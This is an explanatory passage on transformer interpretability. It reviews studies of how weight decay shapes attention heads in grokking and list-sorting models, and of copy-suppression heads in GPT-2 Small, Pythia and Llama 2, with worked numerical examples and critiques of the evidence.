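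The score also compares only where heads attend, not what they write. Heads that attend to the first token on every prompt would match each other well, and moderate weight decay makes such attention sinks more common. Some of the extra stability might therefore come from idle heads.

### Too little and too much decay

Small models learning modular arithmetic show the effects of decay over a much wider range. They often memorise their training examples first and start to get unseen ones right only much later, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), small transformers never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and weaker decay delayed grokking.

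*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) mapped the range in 210 runs of a transformer with four layers and eight heads per layer. The models, trained with AdamW, learned to add numbers modulo 97 from half of the possible pairs.

| Decay | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | Memorises the training pairs and almost never generalises |
| 0.1 to 2 | Nearly always generalises, after about 1,090 passes through the data at 0.1 and 83 at 2 |
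| 10 | All heads have identical attention patterns, and the model fails |

The lower boundary probably reflects the length of training as much as the task. At a decay of 0.1 and Verma's learning rate of 0.001, decay takes 10,000 steps, or roughly 1,090 passes, to shrink an ignored weight by a factor of *e* (one decay time). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) also found a link to decay time, in 1,890 even smaller transformers trained by gradient descent with a penalty. The boundary between memorising and generalising depended on the learning rate multiplied by the decay. The median of that product times the number of steps to grokking was 0.92, so generalisation arrived after about one decay time. A much shorter run may stop too early to generalise.

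With a decay of 1, the average similarity between the attention patterns of heads in the same layer rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the model generalised, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held steady. So heads that look redundant at one checkpoint can later diverge. The heads at a decay of 10 may be identical because decay shrank their query and key weights to almost nothing. All attention scores would then be close to zero, and softmax would spread attention evenly. The heads would match because they had all stopped selecting tokens, so they wouldn't be backups for one another.

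Strong decay can also destroy a solution after the model has learned it. Verma continued 20 runs for 20,000 passes through the data. All five models with a decay of 0.1 still generalised at the end, but only three of the five with a decay of 1 did. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

### Resetting heads during training

The later divergence between heads might be a side effect of changes in the size of the weights. To test this, Verma gave two of the eight heads new random weights around the time the heads differed most. In other runs, Verma capped the size of the weights instead. Each treatment and an untreated control group had ten seeds, at weight decays of 0.015 and 0.05.

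At a decay of 0.05, resetting the heads reduced the later peak in how much the heads' attention varied in spread, while capping the weights had no significant effect. Verma concludes that the structure of the heads' attention, rather than the size of the weights, drives the divergence. But resetting had no significant effect at a decay of 0.015, and the difference between resetting and capping was not significant when both decay levels were combined.

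Replacing specialised heads with random ones makes the heads less diverse for a while, which is also unsurprising. Resetting didn't stop any model from generalising or change its final accuracy, and this result is more relevant to whether the heads were functional. What those heads had learned may have been unnecessary, or the new heads may have learned it again. Holding the two heads' outputs at zero for the rest of training would distinguish these possibilities.

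### Large weights as a sign of importance

Researchers have used weight decay to infer that a component matters. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues examined neurons (single units inside an MLP layer) in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that had unusually large output weights but seemed to have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicted. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the researchers reasoned that these neurons must be important in some other way.

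They tested this by replacing each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens, once as normal and once with the scale of the final layer normalisation held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale did not significantly alter how much the replacement changed the loss. For six of the puzzling neurons, it altered the effect a lot, and in some cases removed most of it. These neurons write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so normalisation divides by a larger number, all the logits move closer together, and the model becomes less confident.

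By inferring importance from weight size, Stolfo and colleagues found a real mechanism that a test of direct effects alone would have missed. But they measured the size of the change in loss and ignored its sign, so this test shows that the neurons matter without showing that they help on balance. In further tests, neurons that lower confidence improved predictions when the model was wrong and made them worse when it was right. The six neurons were also chosen for their odd combination of properties, so we can't use them to estimate how often large weights indicate importance.

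Kosson and colleagues' formula suggests that unusually large weights are better evidence of a function than ordinary-sized ones. Under AdamW, noise can hold weights at a moderate size, which is the same for all weight vectors in a model with the same number of entries, so ordinary-sized weights are weak evidence. Weights far above that size need consistent gradients from the loss, which makes a head with an unusually large OV circuit a good candidate for ablation.

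## Head types in a transformer that sorts lists

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a language model to find out why one of its heads exists. But a transformer that only sorts short lists trains so quickly that they can change its data, number of heads or weight decay and see which kinds of head form. Urdshals and Urdshals did this with two-headed models on 35 datasets, and with a few models that had one, three or four heads. Callum McDougall had set the original model as a puzzle in *Mech Interp Challenge October* (2023).

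### The task and the model

The model reads ten different whole numbers from 0 to 50 in random order, then a separator, then the same numbers in ascending order. With three numbers, a training sequence might be 8, 3, 5, separator, 3, 5, 8. The model has to predict the smallest number at the separator and the next number at each position in the sorted half. Predictions in the unsorted half don't count towards the loss.

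The standard model has one layer with two heads, layer normalisation and no MLP. Its residual stream has 96 dimensions, and each head has 48. The researchers trained it on 150,000 lists using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.005. Its loss on new lists matched its loss on the training lists, so it had learned to sort rather than just memorising examples.

Bagiński and Kolly had already shown in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (2023) that the task needs only one head, and that extra heads led to more complex algorithms. The one-headed model in *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, the 2024 forum version of the study, reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 100 training steps.

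### Sorting one list

For the list 15, 40, 3, 12, 28, 10, 47, 21, 34, 6, the model should output 12 after 10 in the sorted half.

The QK circuit gives its highest scores to numbers just above the current one, and the scores fall with distance. Numbers at or below the current one score very low. Suppose the current number is 10 and the score drops by 0.5 for each whole number, so 12 scores 6, 15 scores 4.5 and 21 scores 1.5. Softmax gives them attention weights of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, with almost nothing left for the rest of the list. The OV circuit then copies what the head attends to. If every diagonal entry of the OV circuit is 10, the head adds 8.1 to the logit of 12 and 1.8 to the logit of 15, making 12 the clear top prediction. Qi and Zhong found essentially the same algorithm in another sorting transformer.

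Attention is less reliable when several numbers lie close together. McDougall's solution to the puzzle, in *Mech Interp Challenge November*, describes cases where the model attends more to the second number above the current one than to the first, yet still gets the answer right. It can do so because attending to a number also slightly raises the numbers just below it and slightly lowers those just above it. For example, say the head puts 0.45 of its attention on 12 and 0.55 on 15. Attending to 12 adds 10 to 12 and takes 2 from 15, while attending to 15 adds 10 to 15 and 3 to 12:

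| Logit | From attending to 12 | From attending to 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 | 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 | 6.15 |
| 15 | 0.45 × −2 = −0.9 | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | 4.6 |

The entries off the diagonal rescue the prediction.

The model is bad at large jumps, such as from 10 to 40, because they are rare in the training lists. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the QK tables of the standard model into regions according to which head copied which numbers. The four regions that handle large jumps accounted for less than 1 per cent of training cases, and their average loss was between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 elsewhere. In two of the four, the scores rose with distance when they should have fallen. Part of a useful head can evidently work badly if it is rarely used in training.

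### From overlapping heads to separate ranges

During the first hundred or so steps, the loss falls steeply and both heads develop positive diagonals. The heads then copy overlapping ranges of numbers, and the loss changes little. From about step 1,000, they begin to divide the numbers between them, which Urdshals and Urdshals call vocabulary-splitting. One head copies certain blocks of neighbouring numbers and the other copies the blocks in between. The loss falls further, and the standard model stays in this state until training ends. In McDougall's original model, the division was uneven, with one head handling roughly 28 to 37 and the other nearly everything else.

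The blocks are smaller when the numbers in the training lists are closer together. Urdshals and Urdshals explain this by the slope of the attention scores. In the worked example, 12 scores 1.5 points higher than 15 because the slope is 0.5 and the numbers are 3 apart. If they were 1 apart, the slope would have to be three times as steep to give the same margin. A head can have a steeper slope, relative to the overall size of its weights, if its scores only have to fall across a short block. Consistent with this explanation, the average slope multiplied by the average gap between neighbouring numbers stayed nearly constant while the average gap varied about tenfold. The researchers didn't change the slopes directly to see whether the blocks changed too.

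They regard splitting as a simplification because the local learning coefficient (LLC) falls while the heads split. But the LLC also fell slightly in the one-headed model, where no split is possible, and they acknowledge in the forum version that the evidence linking the fall to specialisation isn't conclusive.

### When one head turns negative

To reduce the gaps between numbers, the researchers repeatedly discarded lists with large gaps until the average fell from 4.7 to 2.2. A model trained on the remaining lists started out much like the standard one. But after the two heads split the numbers between them, one head's share kept shrinking as the other took over its blocks. Once the first head had no range left, it developed a negative diagonal across all the numbers. The other head now copied the whole range, and the two heads' QK circuits became similar. Urdshals and Urdshals call this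 end state copy suppression because it resembles a mechanism in GPT-2.

The change seems to go only one way. When the researchers trained the finished standard model further on the closely spaced lists, it changed from splitting to copy suppression. Training the suppressing model further on the standard lists did not bring splitting back. A model can move gradually from splitting to suppression because one head can lose its blocks a little at a time, but the researchers see no similarly smooth path in the other direction. They also argue that the suppressing model sits in a broader basin of the loss, since its LLC is lower. That comparison is shaky because they measured the two LLCs on different data and with different sampling settings.

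A trained model can therefore contain a suppressing head because of what it learned from earlier data, even though someone who saw only the later training lists would expect splitting.

On still more uniform data, the weaker head's circuits ended up orders of magnitude smaller than the other head's, a state the researchers call one-head sorting. The weaker head's weights have shrunk, whereas idle language-model heads that attend to the first token keep their weights and may become active on other inputs.

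### How much the gaps vary

The average gap doesn't determine the end state. To vary the spread of the gaps separately, Urdshals and Urdshals built lists from gaps within a fixed range, starting at 2. These are the results for lists with an average gap of 5.0 to 5.2:

| Allowed gaps | Variance of the gaps | End state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9, 10 or 11 | 4.9–6.8 | One-head sorting |
| 2 to 12, 13, 15, 17 or 19 | 7.6–10.5 | Copy suppression |
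| 2 to 21, 23, 25 or 27 | 10.8–11.0 | Vocabulary-splitting |

In this family of lists, the second head switches off when the gaps vary little, suppresses when they vary more, and copies a range of its own (splitting) when they vary most. The boundary between suppression and splitting is uncertain because the variances on either side are close, at 10.5 and 10.8, and some datasets gave different end states with different seeds. For those datasets, the researchers reported the most common end state.

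Changing the allowed gaps also changes more than their variance. The nine gaps in a list of ten numbers, averaging 5.2 each, span about 47 of the 50 available steps. Nearly every list must therefore start close to 0 and end close to 50, which makes a number's position in the list a good clue to its value. Drawing the lists from a larger vocabulary would avoid this.

The other families of data have different thresholds:

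| Lists | Average gap | One-head sorting | Copy suppression | Vocabulary-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, with widely spaced lists discarded | 2.0–3.3 | 1.6 | 2.2–2.7 | 3.9–6.3 |
| 13 to 25 numbers, drawn evenly | 2.0–3.7 | 1.9–2.3 | None | 2.6–8.7 |

The figures under each end state are again variances. A variance of 3.9 led to splitting when the average gap was 2.7, but to one-head sorting in a set of fixed-range lists with an average gap of 4.8. Dividing the variance by the square of the average gap, to measure the variation relative to the average, doesn't produce a common threshold either. The result is about 0.40 both for the ten-number lists that gave one-head sorting in this table and for the lists with gaps of 2 to 21, which gave splitting.

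The variance of the gaps influences which heads form, but the outcome can't be predicted from variance alone. Lists of ten numbers with an average gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 produced copy suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with the same average gap and a variance of 2.3 produced one-head sorting. The length of the lists or the shape of the distribution must also matter, unless the difference is due to the random seeds.

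Training on two of the datasets produced heads that fit none of the three states. With lists of only three numbers, one head's OV circuit appeared to copy and the other's to suppress, but the two heads attended differently. The same happened when the researchers corrupted the training lists by swapping neighbouring numbers with a probability of 40 per cent divided by the gap between them. The forum version calls the negative head in such a pair an "anti-state" of the other.

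### Third and fourth heads

Two-headed models always split the numbers on the standard lists, but adding heads produced suppression there too. In a three-headed model, the heads first divided the range, with the third taking only a small part. The other two then took over that part, and the third head's diagonal turned negative around step 5,900. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that the third head's OV circuit was roughly proportional to the negative of the sum of the other two heads' OV circuits.

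With four heads, the model didn't split the numbers neatly among them either. One head turned negative around step 5,000, and the other three shared the numbers unevenly. After 87,000 steps, two of those three were copying similar ranges. One of these two eventually expanded to cover every number and did most of the sorting, while the remaining two copying heads made small adjustments.

These runs support the idea that a suppressing head starts out as a surplus one. Two heads are both useful on the standard lists, but a third is surplus even though the data haven't changed. The runs also make it less likely that suppression requires closely spaced numbers. The larger models had more parameters as well, because each added head had its own 48-entry queries, keys and values.

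When the third head turned negative, the loss fell on closely spaced lists, which the model hadn't trained on, but did not visibly change on the standard lists. Neighbouring numbers are sometimes close together in the standard lists too, so training may have rewarded the head for handling those cases, with a benefit too small to see in the average loss.

### Training without weight decay

Without weight decay, the two-headed model still learned to sort within about 130 steps and later divided the numbers between its heads. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that networks have some preference for simple solutions even when nothing explicitly penalises large weights. However, the division was less complete than with weight decay. It was clearest for numbers below 20, the QK and OV circuits were noisier, and their rank didn't fall.

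This model also had the lowest loss of any the researchers trained, so it predicted the next number better than the models with clean circuits, which may look better organised. On closely spaced lists, which it hadn't seen in training, its loss was about 0.01. Training with weight decay can result in a slightly higher loss because it also favours smaller weights.

In models without layer normalisation, decay did much more harm. The circuits collapsed early in training to a simple low-rank pattern, when accuracy was only 20 per cent. Accuracy reached about 90 per cent after 60,000 steps. With neither layer normalisation nor decay, the model sorted perfectly. Urdshals and Urdshals suspect that decay pushed the circuits into the low-rank pattern before they could learn to sort, which would mean that it removed capacity the model needed.

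All the runs without weight decay used the standard lists and two heads, a setup that produces splitting with weight decay too, so they can't show whether suppressing heads depend on weight decay. To find out, the researchers would have to train without weight decay on closely spaced lists, or on the standard lists with three heads.

### Which kind of weight decay

How fast weight decay could have shrunk a head depends on whether it was applied as a penalty inside Adam or as AdamW's separate shrinkage of the weights. The paper names Adam as the optimiser but cites the AdamW paper, *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. The citation doesn't establish which form was used. In PyTorch, which such models usually run on, Adam's weight decay is a penalty by default. A forum thread, *Weight_decay in torch.Adam*, points out that PyTorch's documentation for plain Adam once cited the same AdamW paper,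 even though the code applied an ordinary penalty.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.005, AdamW's decay shrinks each weight by five millionths of its value per step, so a weight that does not affect the loss would take 200,000 steps to shrink by a factor of *e*. Yet in the model without layer normalisation, the rank of the circuits dropped sharply between steps 71 and 348, and it did not when the researchers also removed weight decay. By step 348, AdamW would have shrunk a weight that does not affect the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. A penalty added to the gradient before Adam rescales it could have moved that weight by up to about 0.35, enough to reduce a weight that started at a few hundredths to zero.

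AdamW alone would need about 460,000 steps to make an ignored head's output 100 times smaller, so the weight decay was very probably a penalty inside Adam. A tiny shrinkage early in training could conceivably have led the model to develop differently, but the one-head sorting is also evidence for the penalty.

If the weight decay was a penalty added to the loss, a head's survival is better evidence that it has a function than it would be under AdamW. For instance, if the squares of the suppressing head's weights added up to 10, shrinking the head by 1 per cent would raise the loss by 0.0005. That increase is small, but a penalty inside Adam would quickly shrink a head that did not lower the loss. This holds only if training came close to a minimum, which is more plausible for a model that sorts lists than for a large language model.

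### Decay and the shrinking head

Urdshals and Urdshals propose that weight decay drives the whole sequence. When the gaps in the lists vary little, a second head doesn't improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty on its weights, so decay shrinks it. A head can be responsible for a range of numbers only if its output outweighs the other head's there. Once the second head is too small for this, the larger head takes over, and the small one lowers the loss by adjusting the larger head's output across the whole range. On lists with the most uniform gaps, even this benefit is too small to offset the penalty, and the small head disappears.

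The sizes of the heads fit this account. The weaker head's typical weight, relative to the total for all heads, was largest in splitting models, smaller in suppressing ones and smallest in one-head sorting, and the three ranges did not overlap. The researchers had labelled the end states from the circuits, without consulting these sizes, so the separation isn't an artefact of the labelling.

The bands don't show that decay caused the change. A head that makes small corrections needs only small weights, so the same bands could appear if something else made the head turn negative and it shrank as a result. The head's range shrank before the switch, which is better evidence because that is the order expected if decay were the cause. But when the lists are simple, the loss alone might favour having one head cover the range.

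Varying the strength of the decay would distinguish between these explanations. On lists near a threshold, stronger decay should turn splitting into suppression and suppression into one-head sorting, and weaker decay should do the reverse. Urdshals and Urdshals expect the thresholds to depend on decay strength but haven't checked.

The account also does not explain why a small head would subtract, since the limit on how small a head can be while controlling a range gives no reason for it to do so. In principle, a small head could help by copying weakly instead.

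### What the suppressing head contributes

Without the suppressing head, the model trained on closely spaced lists sorted as accurately as before, but its loss rose slightly. The entropy of its predictions also rose, meaning that the model spread its probability more evenly across numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that the head calibrates the copying head, in this case by making the model more confident.

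The rise in entropy provides little information beyond the rise in loss. In a model that always ranks the right number first, more confidence almost always means a lower loss. Suppose only two numbers are plausible and the probability of the right one falls from 0.98 to 0.97. The loss rises from 0.020 to 0.030, and the entropy rises from 0.098 to 0.135. Nearly any component that helped this model would lower its entropy, whether or not it calibrated the model's predictions.

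The ablations covered only the model with closely spaced lists, where overconfidence is hardly possible. A better test would use lists for which the best predictions are less certain, such as the corrupted lists. A model trained on those should still favour the right order, but with less confidence. In the model that was trained on them, one head became an anti-state of the other. If that head calibrates, removing it should make the model overconfident and raise its loss on corrupted lists.

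It is also unclear how a head with a negative diagonal makes the right number more likely. Layer normalisation offers one possible answer. If the copying head puts 0.8 of its attention on 12 and 0.2 on 15, it writes 0.8 of one direction and 0.2 of another. Suppose the second head is a quarter as strong and attends a little less sharply, with 0.6 on 12 and 0.4 on 15. For simplicity, let the two directions be at right angles, with nothing else in the stream. Normalisation divides by the length of the combined vector, so the final lead of 12 over 15 depends on their difference relative to that length:

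| Second head | Amounts of 12 and 15 | Difference | Length | Lead after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Copies | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Suppresses | 0.65, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Subtracting a blurrier copy sharpens the prediction, while adding it makes the prediction less certain. This would explain why the small head turns negative, and why it can be useful even though the two heads have similar QK circuits. If both heads attended in exactly the same way, the second would change nothing after normalisation. A real model's residual stream also contains other things, such as the current number's embedding, which would weaken the effect.

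Urdshals and Urdshals didn't test this mechanism. The head might instead attend more to the wrong number than to the right one, or rely on entries off the diagonal, like those that correct close predictions in McDougall's model. Ablating the head with the normalisation scale held fixed would show how much of its benefit comes from normalisation. Comparing the two heads' attention on individual lists would show whether the suppressing head's attention is blurrier.

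### Is the suppressing head functional?

The suppressing head is unlikely to be a backup for the copying head. Both heads are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output. Removing the copying head therefore leaves the suppressing head's attention pattern and output unchanged, and only the final normalisation can change its effect on the logits. It can't take over the missing work, and a head with a negative diagonal would lower the logits of the numbers it attends to. It also can't respond to errors in the copying head's output, so any correction it makes must have been fitted during training.

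The spandrel reading is only slightly more plausible. Compression explains many useless weights in language models, but this model has little need for it, since its residual stream has 96 dimensions for just 52 tokens. The negative diagonal appears across the entire range, and the loss rises when the head is removed. Both findings count against the diagonal being a by-product of something else, such as a change in the copying head. The rise in loss would fit the spandrel reading if the heads were entangled. For example, the copying head might have grown stronger to offset the suppression. But weight decay tends to shrink two heads that merely cancel each other.

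After the head stopped copying numbers, it developed a new pattern covering numbers that it had not been copying. A vestigial head would also lose its original function, but it should then fade, as the second head does in one-head sorting. The case for calling the head vestigial would be stronger in the suppressing model that the researchers continued to train on the standard lists, where suppression may persist only because further training can't return the model to splitting. Measuring the loss on those lists with and without the head would show whether it still helps.

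The head is therefore most likely a working mechanism, though its benefit is very small. Loss is lower with the head than when it is ablated, and an idle head is unlikely to have kept its weights because training probably used a penalty inside Adam. The main weakness is that the ablation and the history come from one kind of training list. The researchers tried three seeds for the standard model, where the number of blocks varied by at most one, but they didn't vary seeds systematically elsewhere.

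The study trained its one-headed model on the standard lists, so it doesn't show whether a second head improves predictions on closely spaced ones. If a one-headed model did just as well on those lists, the suppressing head would help only because the copying head had developed alongside it.

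## Copy-suppression heads in language models

The suppressing head in the sorting model never changed an answer. In GPT-2 Small, two heads strongly suppress the right answer on the task where researchers found them. There is better evidence that these two heads are functional than there is for almost any other puzzling head, even though they look harmful.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A few late heads, which the researchers called name movers, carried out most of the final step by attending to "Mary" and copying it.

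To measure each head's direct effect, the researchers replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated people. This reduced the right name's lead for the three main name movers but increased it for head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. These two "negative name movers" also attend to "Mary", the right name, but lower its logit. When the researchers reversed the sign of these two heads' OV circuits, the input name was among the top five outputs 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

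An explanation of how the model performs the task can easily omit such heads. Wang and colleagues' full circuit, which included them, fell 0.46 short of the model's average lead, while a simpler circuit with neither negative heads nor backup heads came within 0.1. The researchers speculated that negative heads help the model hedge, since a confident mistake greatly increases its loss, but they did not test this.

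McDougall and colleagues recount in *Copy Suppression* that Olsson and colleagues had already found similar heads, called anti-induction heads, which do the reverse of induction heads. If "Harry" appears again after "Harry Potter", an anti-induction head attends to "Potter" and lowers its score. Wang and colleagues' negative heads also did this on repeated strings of random tokens.

Both tests are biased against a head that opposes copying. In the names task, the right answer is always a name from earlier in the sentence, and in a repeated string, the next token has always appeared already. In ordinary text, copying often gives the wrong answer.

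### How L10H7 works

McDougall and colleagues therefore studied L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10, on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text. They describe its main role as copy suppression, which has three steps. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", they work as follows:

1. Earlier components predict that the next word is "love", because a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again.
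2. This prediction is present in the residual stream at "and", where L10H7 forms its query. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The OV circuit writes the opposite of the direction that promotes "love". The logit of "love" falls, and "war" overtakes it.

Without the head, the model continues with "love and love".

Here is the same example with invented logits, supposing that "love" and "war" are the only candidates and that the head subtracts 1.5 from "love":

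| | Logits of love, war | Probability of war | Loss if the word is war | Loss if the word is love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before L10H7 | 2.0, 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| After L10H7 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

The head lowers the loss by 0.66 when the next word is "war" and raises it by 0.84 when the next word is "love". It therefore lowers the average loss only if repeating the word would be wrong in more than about 56 per cent of such cases.

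Real text has many places where a model would wrongly repeat an earlier word. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the earlier layers predict a third "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords". McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its benefit. In 80 per cent of the sample, the head met a strict definition of copy suppression. The suppressed token had to be among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose scores it lowered most.

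### Evidence from the weights

To use QK and OV tables on a head this deep in the network, McDougall and colleagues had to adapt them. They replaced each token's embedding with the first MLP layer's output for that token, $\tilde E$, which later parts of GPT-2 Small rely on more to identify tokens. For the query, they used the unembedding matrix, because the head should respond to the token that the model is predicting, whatever the current token is. With vectors as rows, the two tables are

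$$\text{QK} = W_U^T W_Q W_K^T \tilde E^T \qquad\qquad \text{OV} = \tilde E\, W_V W_O W_U$$

For 95.72 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the model predicts a token, the head attends most to that same token. For 84.70 per cent, the token it attends to is among the ten, out of about 50,000, whose scores it lowers most. The tokens it suppresses least include "of" and "the", and there is little reason to predict these words just because they appeared earlier.

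The first result does show that L10H7 responds to predictions. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that simply looks for earlier copies of the current token might produce a similar table. But when the researchers used $\tilde E$ for the query as well, the match was much weaker.

The head also responds to something other than the direction that promotes the predicted token, but it isn't known what. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention from that direction alone, they recovered 25 per cent of its effect. Allowing for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61 per cent. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head had attended to a capitalised word, which suggests that the calculation was missing cases of copy suppression rather than a separate function.

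### What the 76.9 per cent measures

To find out how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers replaced everything else in its output with averages. At each position, they kept only what the head reads from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the token's own logit.

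They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence with only copy suppression left, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the average after mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect. If full ablation moved the predictions by 0.100, a result of 76.9 per cent would mean that the stripped-down head stayed within 0.023 of the intact model.

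The 76.9 per cent figure is not the share of texts on which L10H7 suppresses copying, or the share of the head's benefit that comes from doing so. It also excludes the head's effects through later components. The figure needs a baseline because the two halves of the procedure often preserved more than half of the effect of other late heads. L10H7 scored higher than any of them, but some of its score reflects how easy the test is to score well on.

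Copy suppression reproduced 82 per cent of the head's net reduction in loss, but only 45 per cent of the changes in loss when the researchers counted increases and decreases alike. The mechanism therefore explains the head's average benefit better than its effect on individual predictions.

### Loss and confidence

GPT-2 Small's average loss on this text is about 3.03. Removing L10H7's direct effect raised the loss by 0.0102, and removing its effects through later components raised it by about another 0.0016. These increases are small, but the model has 144 heads and L10H7 acts strongly on only a small share of tokens.

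Counting the predictions a head harms is a poor way to find harmful heads. L10H7 harms nearly as many predictions as it helps, but most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and two of the model's heads harm most predictions while still lowering the average loss.

McDougall and colleagues also looked at the model's confidence. Most heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens and make the model more overconfident. L10H7 spreads probability out and reduces overconfidence, more than any other head. (They also write that removing its direct effect tips the model from overconfident to underconfident. This contradicts their own measurement and is probably a slip.)

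Better calibration is a benefit, but it is not independent evidence of what the head is for. A head that lowers the leading prediction will usually make the model less confident, whatever caused the head to form. By contrast, Urdshals and Urdshals found that the suppressing head in the sorting model, which can't read the copying head's output, makes the model slightly more confident.

### General or selective suppression

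If L10H7 follows a general rule, it should suppress copies even when they are correct. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several families of models by how strongly they opposed the right answer on the names task and on repeated random tokens. Among heads that opposed it on both, the two scores were positively correlated, and L10H7 had the highest score in GPT-2 Small on each task. The random strings contain no names or grammar, so the head can't be relying on either when it suppresses copies there.

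Francesco Ortu and colleagues ran an experiment that tests the same idea. They gave models a false statement, for example that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, followed by the start of the same sentence. Strengthening L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, made GPT-2 Small give the true answer more often. The researchers interpreted these heads as helping the model recall facts by suppressing the false answer.

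Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment on 10,000 prompts. GPT-2 Small gave the true answer 412 times with the heads unchanged, and 5,032 times when they multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five. When they then put the true answer in the first sentence, the model gave it less than 90 per cent of the time at five times the normal attention, and less than 70 per cent at ten times. This suggests that the heads suppress true answers as well as false ones.

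Whether GPT-2 Small answered correctly also depended on what else it could copy. In 62 per cent of the prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer. With attention multiplied by ten, the model got 71 per cent of those prompts right but only 23 per cent of the rest, so suppressing one copied answer had mostly led it to copy another.

Multiplying attention by ten takes a head far outside its normal range, since softmax never gives a token a weight above one. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what the heads write, but weaker evidence of when they write it. Campregher and colleagues also found that heads' effects varied with the kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, one head favoured the copied word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Suppression can therefore vary in strength even if it doesn't depend on whether the suppressed word is true.

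L10H7 may be an unusually clear example of copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues also found copy-suppression heads in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so these heads can form without it. The heads they found in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models had much weaker effects. On the names task, Llama 2's heads did not divide into positive and negative heads. The researchers suggest that larger models spread the work over more heads.

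*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions that call for several answers. In the late layers, attention to an answer the model had already given lowered that answer's logit, which helps the model avoid repeating it. Most heads both promoted and suppressed to some degree, so few were specialists like L10H7.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports a related effect in Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Negating a prompt should make the model abandon its original answer. When the researchers replaced what one head reads from the answer tokens with its value from the prompt without the negation, the log-probability of the original answer rose by 0.129, so the head had been helping to lower it. It is unclear whether the head does this by detecting a prediction, as L10H7 does.

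### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues say outright that they do not know why language models form these heads. They offer three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing overconfidence | Once a prediction is nearly certain, more confidence gains little if it is right and costs a lot if it is wrong | L10H7 lowers overconfidence, but this might be a side effect |
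| Correcting naive copying | Early heads learn to copy words that have appeared, and later heads learn to trim this back | "Love and love" is a clear case |
| Cancelling repetition of the current token | If embedding and unembedding share a matrix, each token directly promotes itself as the next one | The strongest such heads are in models with a shared matrix, but others have them too |

L10H7's failure to suppress words such as "of" fits all three. The model does little naive copying of these words, so L10H7 has little to correct. Their unembedding vectors are also short, which makes confident prediction or strong self-promotion less likely.

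The researchers add that what first caused a head to form may differ from how it lowers the loss now. For instance, L10H7 often makes a word related to the one it attends to less likely, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons". It may have learned this only after it formed for some other reason. They propose checking saved checkpoints to see whether suppression appears along with copying.

### Copying first, suppression later

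In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on the names task throughout training. Early on, all three chose the wrong, repeated name more often than the right one. At step 2,000, the smallest chose the right name only 32 per cent of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Its accuracy also dipped below 50 per cent in all nine additional runs, which used different seeds, data orders or starting weights.

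A set of heads that copied the repeated name was part of the cause. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, every model's output shifted toward the right name relative to the wrong one. When they changed what the heads read at the name's first mention, the heads promoted the substitute.

In each finished model, they identified the head whose replacement most reduced the right name's lead. These heads attend to the repeated name and lower it. Dahiya and Blondin then traced the same heads back to the checkpoint with the worst accuracy:

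| Model | Head | Attention to the repeated name, early and final | Direct push on its logit, early and final | Gap closed by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | L8H9 | 0.9%, 93.4% | −0.03, −6.22 | 35% |
| 410M | L12H12 | 6.2%, 33.6% | −0.005, −2.10 | 68% |
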